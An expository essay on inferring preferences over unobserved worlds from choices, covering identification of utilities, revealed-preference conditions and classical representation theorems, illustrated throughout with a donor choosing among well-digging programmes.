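# When choices based on observations reveal preferences over worlds

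## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Economists and decision theorists often infer what people want from what they choose. They assume that a person picks the option she considers best, and ask which preferences would explain her choices. The inference is harder when she cares about things she will never observe, because her choices can respond only to what she observes. It is far from obvious how much an outsider can learn about preferences that extend beyond her observations.

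Suppose a donor gives money once, to one of three programmes that dig village wells. Some months later she receives a good or bad report on the well, but she never finds out whether it works. The programmes differ in how often their wells work and in how reliably their reports indicate whether a well works.

| Programme | Probability that the well works | Probability of a good report if it works | Probability of a good report if it does not |
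|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

If she gives to A, she wants more than just a good report, because otherwise she would have given to C. But her choice may still not show that she values working wells. She might care only about the report she receives, and value a good report from A above one from C because A's reports are better evidence. Could any amount of observation distinguish this donor from one who wants the village to have water?

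*A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus 2020) models an altruist who enjoys believing that he has done good. He may never learn the result, and he believes the most favourable account that the evidence does not rule out. For example, the sponsor of a child overseas may picture the child fed and at school when the child has gone hungry or failed his exams. In the wells example, no report from any of the three programmes rules out a working well, so this altruist can believe in the well whichever report arrives. As far as the village goes, he is therefore indifferent between A, B and C. He also prefers to hear nothing after he has given, whereas someone who cares about the outcome places no value on news that comes too late to act on. Niehaus notes that if feedback always revealed the truth, the model would reduce to ordinary preferences over outcomes. The donor with the subtler motive is harder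 to detect than this altruist, because she does not fool herself about the odds.

### Worlds and what the donor sees of them

A *world* is a complete way things could be, including facts the donor never observes. In the wells example, we need to record only which programme got the money, whether the well works, and whether the report was good or bad. There are ten possible worlds: four with A, four with B, and two with C, because C never sends a bad report. An *observation* is the information the donor receives, which here is the report. A *history* is everything she has observed and done, in order, up to a given time, and a complete history runs to the end. "Gave to A, received a good report" is one of five complete histories.

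Since a world includes everything the agent sees and does, histories sort the worlds into groups that do not overlap. The essay *Utility versus Reward function* makes this point when comparing two ways of writing down an agent's goals. Here the five complete histories split the ten worlds into five pairs. The well works in one world of each pair but not in the other, and the whole difficulty arises because the donor never finds out which of the two she lives in.

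A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, possibly at random, for each history. This donor acts once, before any report, so her policy is three probabilities, one per programme. If she gave again the next year, her policy would also have to cover what she does after each of the five histories. Even a donor who cares only about the village can choose only among such rules, because she learns about the outside world only through observations.

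Her *world model* consists of her probabilities for worlds and observations, given her actions. The table above is a small example. Its first column of probabilities describes how her action affects the village, and the other two describe how the report depends on what happened there. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, divides an agent's world model into the same two parts and adds that the world need not behave as the model predicts. His example is a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address. Even if its goals are friendly, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

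Whether the well works is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the world model that the agent does not observe. The essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that most of what people value is latent in this sense. Nobody observes a tree directly, let alone another person's happiness; people infer both from light and sound. A woman may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Her hope is about his actual happiness, not her estimate of it.

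A *utility over worlds* gives each world a number, and the agent maximises its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes an act's expected utility as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each outcome. Suppose the donor assigns 1 to a working well and 0 to a failed one, whatever report she receives. Then the expected utility of giving to A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so she gives to A. The utilities describe what she is trying to bring about, not a reward she receives, and she may never learn whether the well works.

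### What it takes to identify a utility

Econometricians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the model's assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) counts more than two dozen variants of the term and finds that they share this idea. Two values are *observationally equivalent* if both could give rise to the same data. If two utilities would lead the donor to make the same choices, then no number of observed choices can show which one is hers.

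Data can also narrow down a quantity without determining it. In Lewbel's example, a survey shows what share of their budgets people spend on food. The share they spend on clothes is still unknown, but it must lie between zero and the share left after food.

Choices can never narrow a utility down to literally "only one possible value". Suppose the donor values a working well at 10 and a failed one at −5, instead of 1 and 0. Programme A is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, B is worth 2.5 and C −0.5, so their order is unchanged. In general, if v = au + b with a greater than zero, every expected utility x becomes ax + b, because the probabilities sum to one, and every comparison comes out the same, including those between random mixtures of programmes. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature, and no choice the donor makes by maximising expected utility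 can show whether a failed well is "really" worth 0 or −5 to her, or whether the gap between failure and success is 1 or 15.

Lewbel calls such a convention a normalisation and warns that it is harmless only if the conclusions one wants to draw don't depend on it. Setting a failed well at 0 and a working one at 1 assumes that the donor prefers the working one, which her choices must first show. Comparing her numbers with another donor's also cannot show that she cares more.

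A usable definition has to allow for this slack. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives one for rewards in sequential decision problems, and it carries over directly to utilities. Let f(u) be the data that a chooser with utility u would produce, and let T be a set of changes one might make to a utility, such as changes of scale and zero point. The data identify the utility *up to T* if, for any two utilities u and v in the class under consideration, f(u) = f(v) exactly when some change in T turns u into v. This means that every change in T leaves the data as they were, and no other change does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the same idea.

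Anyone who claims to have identified a utility should therefore state what the data are, which utilities were considered, and which changes to the utility the data do not rule out. The wells example shows how much the result depends on each.

If the analyst allows only the class of utilities that depend on whether the well works, the ten worlds reduce to two cases. A donor who gives to A and is not indifferent must then prefer a working well to a failed one. This one choice identifies her utility up to scale and zero point, because all utilities in the class with that preference are rescalings of one another. But the analyst has assumed that she cares about wells, which is what the choice was supposed to reveal.

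Now allow any ten numbers for the ten worlds, and the kind of data starts to matter.

- **One choice.** That she gave to A shows that A is at least as good for her as B and as C. That is all it shows.
- **A whole policy.** For a donor who acts once, this adds nothing ("A, with probability one"). For a donor who gives every year it can add a great deal, though Skalse and colleagues point out that watching an optimal agent reveals its policy only in the situations it actually reaches. Someone who always gives to A never shows what she would do after a bad report from B.
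- **A ranking of all policies.** This covers random policies too. A donor who cares only about wells will rank B level with a policy that gives to A with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. The bare order A, B, C does not contain that 0.4.

The full ranking is by far the most informative of these, and it can prove the analyst wrong. If the donor's balance point were 0.7, no utility that depends only on the well could explain her ranking, given the probabilities in the table. A balance point of 0.4 proves less, because the ranking depends on only three expected utilities, one per programme. Once the arbitrary zero and unit are fixed, a single number remains to determine ten unknowns. For example, a utility that depends only on which programme she funded also gives a balance point of 0.4 if it assigns 0.8 to every world in which she funded A, 0.5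 to every world in which she funded B, and 0.3 to every world in which she funded C. So does a utility that depends only on the reports and values each at what it indicates about the well.

We can try to answer the original question without identifying the whole utility. In *Identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) count a function of the unknown as identifiable if all observationally equivalent candidates give it the same value, even if they differ in other ways. So we can ask only whether the donor, for a given programme and report, would prefer the well to work. With the narrow class of utilities, every candidate that fits a gift to A implies that the donor would. With the wide class, the candidates differ on this, even if they all fit the full ranking of policies.

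How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred utility is used for. Skalse and colleagues say that a use tolerates an ambiguity if all the utilities that fit the data would serve it equally well. A fundraiser can use any of these utilities to predict which of the three programmes the donor will support, but a trustee who has to spend the donor's money after her death, on programmes she never considered, can't rely on just any of them.

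The rule about scale still holds for noisy choices under the standard formula, which Skalse and colleagues also use. If a chooser makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, an unlimited record of her mistakes carries information about the size of differences in utility that a faultless chooser's comparisons of the same two options would lack. But utility appears in the formula only multiplied by a number for how precise the chooser is, so doubling the utilities and halving the precision leaves the pattern of mistakes unchanged. The analyst can therefore determine the unit of utility only by assuming the precision.

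### Utility, beliefs and planning

So far the analyst has known that the donor uses the probabilities in the table and picks the best programme by her own standard. In general, the analyst can't be sure of either. Suppose that she gives to C. She may like good reports. She may care only about wells and wrongly believe that C's wells work nine times in ten. Or she may care about wells and have every probability right, but confuse the chance of a good report with the chance of a working well when she decides. She makes the same donation in each case, so an analyst who assumes that she has no false beliefs and doesn't confuse the probabilities will attribute her choice entirely to her utility.

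An agent's goals, her beliefs, and how well she plans from them are three separate unknowns. Levine states that nobody can recover an agent's goal and world model together from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairings fit the same behaviour. On planning, Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfect, and that their own results assume the data come from the process the analyst has in mind. It still makes sense to begin by assuming that beliefs and planning are known, since anything about her goals that stays hidden under this assumption will also stay hidden without it. A later step drops the assumption.

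An analyst who wants to infer a utility over worlds from choices must first settle what the choices are evidence of. The second step is to find a representation theorem (a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms amount to maximising expected utility) that fits them. The candidates include theorems for agents who cannot observe or describe every event. The analyst must then work out what the unobserved facts hide and when the utility can still be recovered. Unknown beliefs and faulty planning come next, followed by choices that unfold over many steps. The final topic is the argument that one shared model of the world takes fewer resources than a separate value for every observation.

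## Deciding what choices are evidence of

Suppose the donor's choices all fit a utility of 1 for a well that works and 0 for one that fails. An analyst who recovers these numbers may have found only a compact description of her choices, or may have measured a desire that helps to cause them and that she would have even if she never donated.

### Two views of the numbers

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls the choice-first view orthodox. He finds it in the standard reading of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, who start from an agent's preferences among acts and construct probabilities and utilities from them. On this view, if the donor's preferences don't match the expected utilities that an analyst has calculated for her, the analyst has the wrong numbers and the donor has made no mistake. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalist" economists had a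 similar idea in the early twentieth century. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they accepted choices as the only secure evidence about utility and concluded that choices could show that someone prefers tea to coffee, but never by how much.

On the mental-state view, beliefs and desires come first and explain choices. Easwaran suspects this view was dominant from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, and people who apply decision theory in practice often still assume it. On this view, a choice is evidence of a desire only if we assume something about how desires lead to choices, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is evidence of the temperature only if we assume something about how mercury expands.

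The two views differ over what it means to recover a utility. If utilities only summarise preferences, any numbers that reproduce those preferences are correct. If utilities are mental states, the numbers are an estimate of those states, and could be wrong even if they fit every choice the donor would ever make. In the earlier example, one donor wants the village to have water, and the other only values reports for what they indicate about the well. If the two would choose alike in every possible situation, a strict choice-first theorist sees no difference between their utilities, while a mental-state theorist holds that they have different desires, which their choices can't reveal.

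*Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott 2017) uses the name "preference functionalism" for an intermediate view, on which preferences largely or entirely characterise a person's degrees of belief. Elliott counts Savage, Frank Ramsey, Patrick Maher and Donald Davidson among its supporters. A preference functionalist can accept that beliefs are real internal states and hold that each is the belief it is because of the preferences it typically produces.

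### The gap between representation and reality

Elliott separates two ways philosophers have used representation theorems. They have used them descriptively, to say what it is for someone to have certain beliefs and desires, and normatively, to show that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. An analyst who wants to recover a utility needs only the descriptive use.

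Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can do neither job. A theorem shows that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, but one can also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes is a perfect maximiser until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences among acts unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril, yet he still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences among acts are the same, the theorem yields the same utilities as before, and they no longer describe his mind.

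To rule out such cases, the choice-first theorist needs an extra assumption that ties the theorem's numbers to people's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma about the status of this assumption. If it is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have also found that people reliably violate the axioms. Claiming that people *approximately* maximise expected utility doesn't help much, because rival theories at the same level of abstraction approximate their behaviour better. A theorist could limit the claim to people who satisfy the axioms perfectly, but no such people are known.

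The other option is to make the assumption true by definition, so that "utility" means whatever number the theorem yields. Then people who violate the axioms have no utilities. The advice to maximise expected utility also becomes empty, because anyone who has utilities in this sense already follows it.

The same gap appears when we use the axioms normatively. Suppose drinking a glass of aged whisky would best satisfy Jones's desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, since a puritan could consistently have the same ones. So the axioms alone can't show that he ought to act on his actual desires.

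These theorems establish only that one *probability* function is unique, and they assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns the chances that a well works under A, B and C from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 into 3, 0 and about −0.57. The new numbers are not probabilities, but they keep the same order and, with a suitably different decision rule, fit the same preferences. Lyle Zynda responds that only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that it would then make no sense to call one thing *much* more likely than another, although such differences seem to affect, for example, how long people deliberate.

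Easwaran avoids the gap by working in the opposite direction, taking probabilities and utilities as given and deriving the preferences an agent ought to have. He starts with a few cases in which one act is clearly better than another, and adds cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer act A to act B and be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. He extends the ranking by repeating this step, and proves that no later addition contradicts an earlier one, whereas the usual theorems assume consistency. The resulting preferences include all those of classical expected utility theory, but some acts may remain incomparable, such as joining the army and joining the priesthood.

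Easwaran's theory is attractive as a theory of what to do, but it doesn't solve the analyst's problem, because it derives choices from utilities. To infer utilities from choices, the analyst has to assume that the donor prefers what she ought to prefer, and that assumption is false of Holmes after his injury.

Elliott offers the choice-first theorist two replies. One comes from Maher, who holds that an attribution of beliefs and utilities is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any competing interpretation. On this account, Holmes could not have acquired Moriarty's desires while keeping all his old preferences. Meacham and Weisberg would answer that this is the kind of extra assumption that needs defending. The other reply is that the choice-first view isn't tied to expected utility. A preference functionalist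 can also use theorems for theories that fit the experiments better, such as cumulative prospect theory. This deals with much of the experimental evidence, but the analyst may then get different utilities from the same choices depending on the decision rule.

Elliott sympathises with preference functionalism but doesn't think an agent's beliefs and desires depend only on her preferences. Theorems in Savage's style assign probabilities only to facts about the state, the part of the world the agent doesn't choose. Whether the village gets a working well depends partly on which programme the donor funds, so these theorems assign it no probability, though she surely has an opinion about it. Maher and David Lewis also look at how a person's beliefs respond to evidence, which seems right. Choices are the main evidence about desires, but the case for treating them as the only evidence is weak.

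### From menus to a ranking

On either view, the analyst has to turn choices into preferences. In the lecture slides *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean starts from a record of what someone picks from every possible menu. The record may list several picks from one menu if she would be equally happy with any of them. Dean counts x as at least as good as y if she picks x when x and y are the only options. This relation covers every pair because she always picks something. It is a ranking only if it is also transitive, meaning that x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z.

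Two conditions on the record guarantee this:

- If she picks an option from a large menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- If she picks both of two options from a small menu, and picks one of them from a larger menu, she picks the other from the larger menu too.

Dean proves that, for a finite set of options, the donor's choices maximise some utility exactly when they satisfy both conditions. Suppose she picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, and C from {A, C}. Whichever single programme she then picks from all three, she breaks the first condition. If she picks A, she should also have picked it over C; if she picks B, over A; and if she picks C, over B.

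If she never faces the three-programme menu, she breaks neither condition, although no utility can make A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Dean therefore uses a stronger condition for incomplete records, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It says that if a chain of choices leads from x to y, she must never pick y and reject x when both are on the menu. Her choices break this condition because they lead from A through B to C, and she has picked C over A. The stronger condition is useful because complete records are hard to collect. Ten options make over a thousand menus, and twenty make over a million.

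Choices from menus of this kind reveal only how the donor ranks the options. If utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the donor's choices, so do 100, 10 and −100. Measuring how far apart the options are in utility requires choices among gambles, which need their own axioms.

Most of the choices in the record are also ones the donor will never face. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that offering someone a choice can change her beliefs, and with them her preferences. If a stranger offered the donor a choice between a guaranteed working well and a coin toss between a working well and a failed one, she would have to believe that somebody could guarantee wells. Her choice then might not match how she ranks the options now.

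The same textbook uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him. He would stay at home rather than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His choices form the same cycle as the donor's, yet they are easy to understand. To him, staying at home after refusing the mountains is different from staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. If the analyst lists these as two options, the cycle disappears. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

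But this remedy can make any agent's choices consistent. If an analyst labels each option with the menu it came from, the same option never appears on two menus, so the analyst can never find an inconsistency. The conditions can rule out choices only once the analyst has decided which differences between options the agent may care about.

### A utility for every policy

The problem is worse when agents act over time. Any policy that never randomises is optimal under some utility function over complete histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. An agent who follows the policy is then certain to get 1, the maximum.

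Suppose the donor gives twice, starting with A in the first year. After a good report she switches to C, and after a bad one she gives to A again. This is a strange way to help a village, but it is optimal for a utility that assigns 1 to three of the twenty-five histories (A, good, C, good; A, bad, A, good; A, bad, A, bad) and 0 to the rest. If she gave to A again after a good report, her expected utility would drop to 0.22, the probability that A's first report is bad.

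If a policy randomises, we can still make it optimal by assigning 1 to every history made up of actions it might take, but it then ties with policies that always take one of those actions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a general result of this kind for systems that exchange signals with an environment. A policy is the *only* optimal one for some goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic. Their construction treats the system as believing that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for detecting agents by checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something. More observation wouldn't help, since they already assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. They also suspect that explaining a real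 agent's behaviour in this way would rarely, if ever, be useful.

The utility in the construction ignores the village. It still counts as a utility over worlds, because a world includes everything the donor does, and the analyst can give each world the value of its history. So a policy doesn't rule out any account of what the donor cares about in the village unless the analyst restricts which facts her utility can depend on. Suppose the analyst allows only utilities that add a fixed amount for each working well, and that the original table of probabilities holds in both years. Then a donor who wants working wells gives to A twice, one who dislikes them gives to C twice, and only one who is indifferent to them could follow the switching policy.

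A ranking of random policies is harder to fit with a utility function over histories. Suppose the donor prefers tossing a coin between A and C to giving to either outright. If histories leave out the toss itself, no utility function fits this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is halfway between that of giving to A and that of giving to C. The analyst can still fit one by counting the toss as part of the history and supposing that the donor enjoys it.

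This flexibility is central to a dispute about *coherence arguments*, arguments that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility will accept sure losses. The donor with cyclic preferences, for example, would pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C, ending up with the programme she started with and less money. Some writers on AI conclude that advanced systems will come to maximise expected utility, will therefore pursue goals, and will be dangerous if their goals differ from ours. Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility, and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Grace (2021) illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility that is 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

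No one in this exchange disputes the construction, but they disagree about what remains of the original argument. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. Grace's essay is titled *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and another reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah seems right about the logic. The donor's three swaps are a loss only if she cares about her money and the final programme. If she enjoys swapping, she got what she paid for. The axioms include no premise about what agents are likely to care about, so any push towards goals must come from adding one.

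### What a finite record can show

Even with a suitable restriction on utilities, no analyst sees a complete ranking. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that estimates from a finite record can fit every choice and still converge to the wrong answer as the record grows. A uniqueness theorem is therefore not enough to show that choices reveal the utility, though theorists often assume it is.

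To adapt their counterexample to the wells, suppose that after k choices the analyst estimates the donor's utility as 1 for a working well and 1 − 1/k for a failed one. With k = 10, programmes A, B and C have expected utilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93. With k = 1,000, they have 0.9998, 0.9995 and 0.9993. Every estimate is a legitimate rescaling of the donor's true utility, so it ranks the programmes correctly. But in the limit both outcomes have utility 1, and the analyst concludes that the donor is indifferent between all options.

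To prevent this, the analyst has to fix the worst outcome at 0 as well as the best at 1, and so has to know which outcome is better. Chambers and colleagues rank outcomes by money. In their experiments, people choose between acts that pay a sum of money, or a lottery over sums, in each state. They assume preferences are *monotone*, meaning that an act that pays more in every state is at least as good, and they set the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and of the largest to 1. This rules out total indifference from the start.

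Dean shows why some such assumption is needed even without limits. If we see only one pick from each menu, any record of choices is consistent with the chooser being indifferent among all the options. But suppose a shopper always prefers more, and she buys one basket when she could have bought another and had money left over. She could have afforded something better than the second basket, so she must strictly prefer the one she bought.

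Chambers and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences are continuous and monotone, some sequence of experiments, each a finite list of pairwise choices, recovers them in the limit. Any continuous and monotone preferences that exactly match her first k choices converge to her true ones as k grows, and the normalised utilities converge too. If she maximises expected utility, the estimates of her beliefs also converge.

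They also allow for mistakes. The chooser may err more on some pairs than on others, as long as her probability of picking the better option always exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The analyst picks the utility that agrees with the most choices. If the class of possible preferences is not too rich, this estimate converges to the truth, but the guaranteed error can shrink very slowly. For options described by three numbers, and utilities that can't change too steeply, halving that error takes 64 times as many choices. If the analyst instead assumes that scaling two options up or down together never changes their order, halving it takes 4,096 times as many.

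Few people would dispute that more money is better, but the analyst has to infer from the donor's choices whether she thinks a working well is better. The analyst can do this only after restricting what the donor's utility may depend on.

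## Choosing a representation theorem

Determining the donor's utility requires both a restriction on what it may depend on and her preferences over a rich set of options. Her ranking of three programmes alone would barely constrain the utility's numerical values. Four classical theorems give axioms under which preferences determine a utility, and they differ mainly in the options the agent has to compare.

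John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern start from a ranking of lotteries with known probabilities. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) starts from a ranking of acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern take probability as given and derive utility, whereas Savage derives both. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann combine the two approaches by letting an act yield a lottery in each state. Richard Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions, such as "the well works", and Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) supplies its existence and uniqueness theorems.

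| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Main assumptions | What follows | How unique it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries with known probabilities | Complete and transitive ranking, continuity, independence | Utility of consequences | Fixed up to scale and zero |
| Savage | Functions from states to consequences | Seven postulates; an act for every way of attaching consequences to states | Probability of events and utility of consequences | Probability fixed, utility fixed up to scale and zero, if a consequence is worth the same in every state |
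| Anscombe and Aumann | Functions from states to lotteries | The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms; the same ranking of lotteries in every state | Probability of states and utility of consequences | As for Savage, with the same proviso |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions | Complete and transitive ranking, continuity, averaging, impartiality; every proposition divides further | Probability and utility of the same propositions | Probability and utility can change together |

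### Lotteries and the standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's first two axioms are that the donor can compare any two lotteries and that her ranking is transitive. The first is hard for anyone to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking another axiom.

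The third axiom is continuity. If she prefers f to g and g to h, then a mixture of f and h is better than g if the chance of f is high enough, and worse than g if it is low enough. This rules out infinitely bad consequences. Savage points out that people who call their own death infinitely bad can't mean it if they would cross the street to greet a friend, because crossing carries a small risk of being killed.

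The fourth axiom is independence. If she prefers f to g, she also prefers a 30% chance of f, with h otherwise, to a 30% chance of g, with h otherwise. This must hold for every h and every percentage above zero. Independence lets the analyst value each outcome of a lottery separately and add up the results.

Given these axioms, the analyst can measure utility by the *standard gamble*, in which the donor compares a certain outcome with a lottery between a better and a worse one. Suppose a well may work all year, run dry every summer, fail, or bring up poisoned water. After checking that the donor prefers a year-round well to a failed one, the analyst sets their utilities at 1 and 0. The donor then chooses between a summer-dry well for certain and a lottery that gives a year-round well with probability p and a failed one otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 0.9 and the certain well at p =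 0.5. The analyst varies p between these values until she is indifferent, at p = 0.7. The utility of the summer-dry well is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A poisoned well is worse than a failed one, so the failed well is now the certain option. Suppose she is indifferent between a failed well and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a year-round well and a 0.2 chance of a poisoned one. If u is the utility of the poisoned well, then 0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u, so u = −4.

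We can test these numbers. If they are right, she should be indifferent between a summer-dry well and a lottery with a 0.94 chance of a year-round well and a 0.06 chance of a poisoned one, because 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × (−4) = 0.7. If she insists on 0.99 instead of 0.94, no utility function fits all three of her answers, so either she has made a mistake or she violates an axiom.

Her answers determine her utility function except for its scale and zero. Any other utility function that fits them also puts the summer-dry well seven tenths of the way from the failed well to the year-round one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expected Utility* proves this uniqueness for anyone who is not indifferent between all lotteries.

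In practice, the analyst can't offer the donor a real choice for every comparison. Savage imagines a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer. Once the man has chosen the swim, nobody can find out whether he preferred the shower to the beer, because he would now be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Under a remedy that W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage, the donor would rank all three programmes, the analyst would draw two at random, and the money would go to whichever she had ranked higher. This gives her a reason to rank all three honestly. For his own purposes, Savage was content to ask people what they would do.

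### Getting probabilities from bets

The standard gamble works only if the donor believes the probabilities the analyst quotes. Savage instead derives the donor's probabilities from her preferences among acts.

In Savage's theory, a state describes everything relevant, but it can't include whether A's well works, since that depends on the donor's choice. One of his examples suggests a way round this. A cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, so Savage counts four states, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg with a yes or no answer to that question. The donor's states can likewise specify what each programme *would* do with her money, including whether its well would work and which report it would send. There are four possibilities for A, four for B and two for C, which makes 32 states.

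*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) describes how Allan Gibbard turned these requirements into explicit conditions on belief. The agent must be certain that the state does not depend on what she does, and that her act and the state together determine everything she cares about.

Savage's seven postulates, in words, are:

- She can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
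- If two acts differ only when some event occurs, her preference between them does not depend on what they both yield when it doesn't occur.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it given any event that she doesn't consider virtually impossible.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- She prefers at least one consequence to another.
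- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing what either act yields in any one of them would not reverse her preference.
- If every consequence of one act is at least as good as a second act taken as a whole, the first act is at least as good as the second, and the same holds with "at most".

The second postulate comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win.

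A bet pays a prize if an event occurs and something worse if it doesn't. If the donor would rather bet on A's well working than on B's, in this theory she considers A's success more probable. The fourth postulate ensures that her preference between the two bets is the same whatever the prize.

We can use coin tosses to turn such comparisons into a number. Suppose she is indifferent between bets on any of the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses. She would rather bet on A's well than on any twelve of these sequences together, but she would rather bet on any thirteen than on A's well. Her probability that A's well would work therefore lies between 12/16 and 13/16. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and might narrow her probability to between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024, or 0.80 to two decimal places. The analyst assumes only that she bets as if the coin were fair. The sixth postulate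 guarantees comparisons as fine as we like even if no such coin exists, and Savage proves that exactly one probability function agrees with them all.

He next derives her utilities. He proves that she must be indifferent between two acts that yield the same finite list of consequences with the same probabilities, whichever events produce them. Each such act is therefore equivalent to a lottery with her own probabilities, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof applies. The analyst can now use standard gambles that pay out on events whose probabilities were learned from her bets.

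The seventh postulate matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences, but Savage and Peter Fishburn found that, together with the other six, it forces utility to be bounded. Someone who valued every additional well as much as the last, without limit, could not satisfy all seven. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's “Foundations of Statistics,” and Other Models* removes this restriction with a condition called truncation-continuity.

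Anscombe and Aumann take a shorter route by assuming a roulette wheel whose probabilities everyone accepts. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes their acts as combinations of horse-race lotteries, whose odds are a matter of opinion, and roulette lotteries, whose odds are objective. In each state, an equal mixture of two acts gives a 50% chance of what the first act would give and a 50% chance of what the second would. With mixtures defined this way, the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern apply to acts as well.

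The analyst can now measure a probability by finding when the donor is indifferent between two options, as MIT OpenCourseWare explains. The first option gives another village a year-round well if A's well would work, and a failed one if it wouldn't. The second gives that village a year-round well with probability π, and a failed one otherwise, regardless of whether A's well would work. If the donor is indifferent at π = 0.8, her probability that A's well would work is 0.8. This method works with only a few states, whereas Savage's sixth postulate requires infinitely many.

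The four axioms alone allow a different utility for each state, so Anscombe and Aumann also require her to rank lotteries the same way in every state she considers possible. Even then, we can infer her probability from the match only if the year-round well is worth the same to her in every state, an assumption we cannot confirm from her choices.

### Constant acts

Savage's third postulate refers to preferences between consequences, but in his theory the donor ranks only acts. He therefore defines these preferences using *constant acts*, which give the same consequence in every state. The donor prefers one consequence to another if she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. Anscombe and Aumann also need constant acts, since a roulette lottery that she receives in every state is one.

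If the consequences are as coarse as "some village gets a working well", a constant act is hard to arrange but not impossible. But coarse consequences cause trouble for the third postulate. Savage considers someone who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. He replies that consequences are really experiences rather than possessions. Examples are a refreshing swim with friends, and sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

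Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that even the swim is uncertain. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so her preference for the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. Broome suggests that whole worlds are a plausible place to stop, because nothing about them is uncertain.

But constant acts make no sense if the consequences are whole worlds. Take the world in which the donor gave to A, the well works and the report is good. The matching constant act must produce this world in all 32 states, including the 24 in which A's well would fail or its report would be bad. No act could do that, and it is unclear what the donor would imagine if she tried to rank it.

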